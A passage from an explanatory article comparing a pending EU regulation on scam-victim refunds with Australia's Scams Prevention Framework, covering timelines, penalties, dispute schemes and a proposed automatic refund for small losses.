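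None of this is law yet. A parliamentary committee approved the rules on 1 December 2026, ahead of the full Parliament's vote on 14 December. EU governments had already backed them by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman. The rules would apply 21 months after entering into force, so if they entered into force in January 2027, most victims would have to wait until October 2028.

Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires firms to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and in May 2026 the government applied it to parts of the banking, phone and digital platform industries, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Firms had to join an outside dispute scheme from 1 September 2026, but most of their duties should start on 31 March 2027. ANAO, Australia's national auditor, had expected them to start by mid-2026.

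A firm that breaks the rules could face a penalty of up to A$50 million per breach, and victims could sue for damages, according to another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The Australian Treasury (2026) says in an explanatory text that victims could also complain to the firm or the dispute scheme. A phone company or platform would therefore have a financial reason to act even when no bank owed a refund.

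The government has also proposed refunding verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, without a full investigation. This would give firms more reason to prevent small scams, which British banks can partly ignore because of the £100 deduction. The automatic refund would cover the patio buyer's delivery fee but not a loss like Helen's. She would have to show that a firm had failed in its duties, and the exchange that sent her tokens to the scammers isn't in any of the three industries the framework covers so far.
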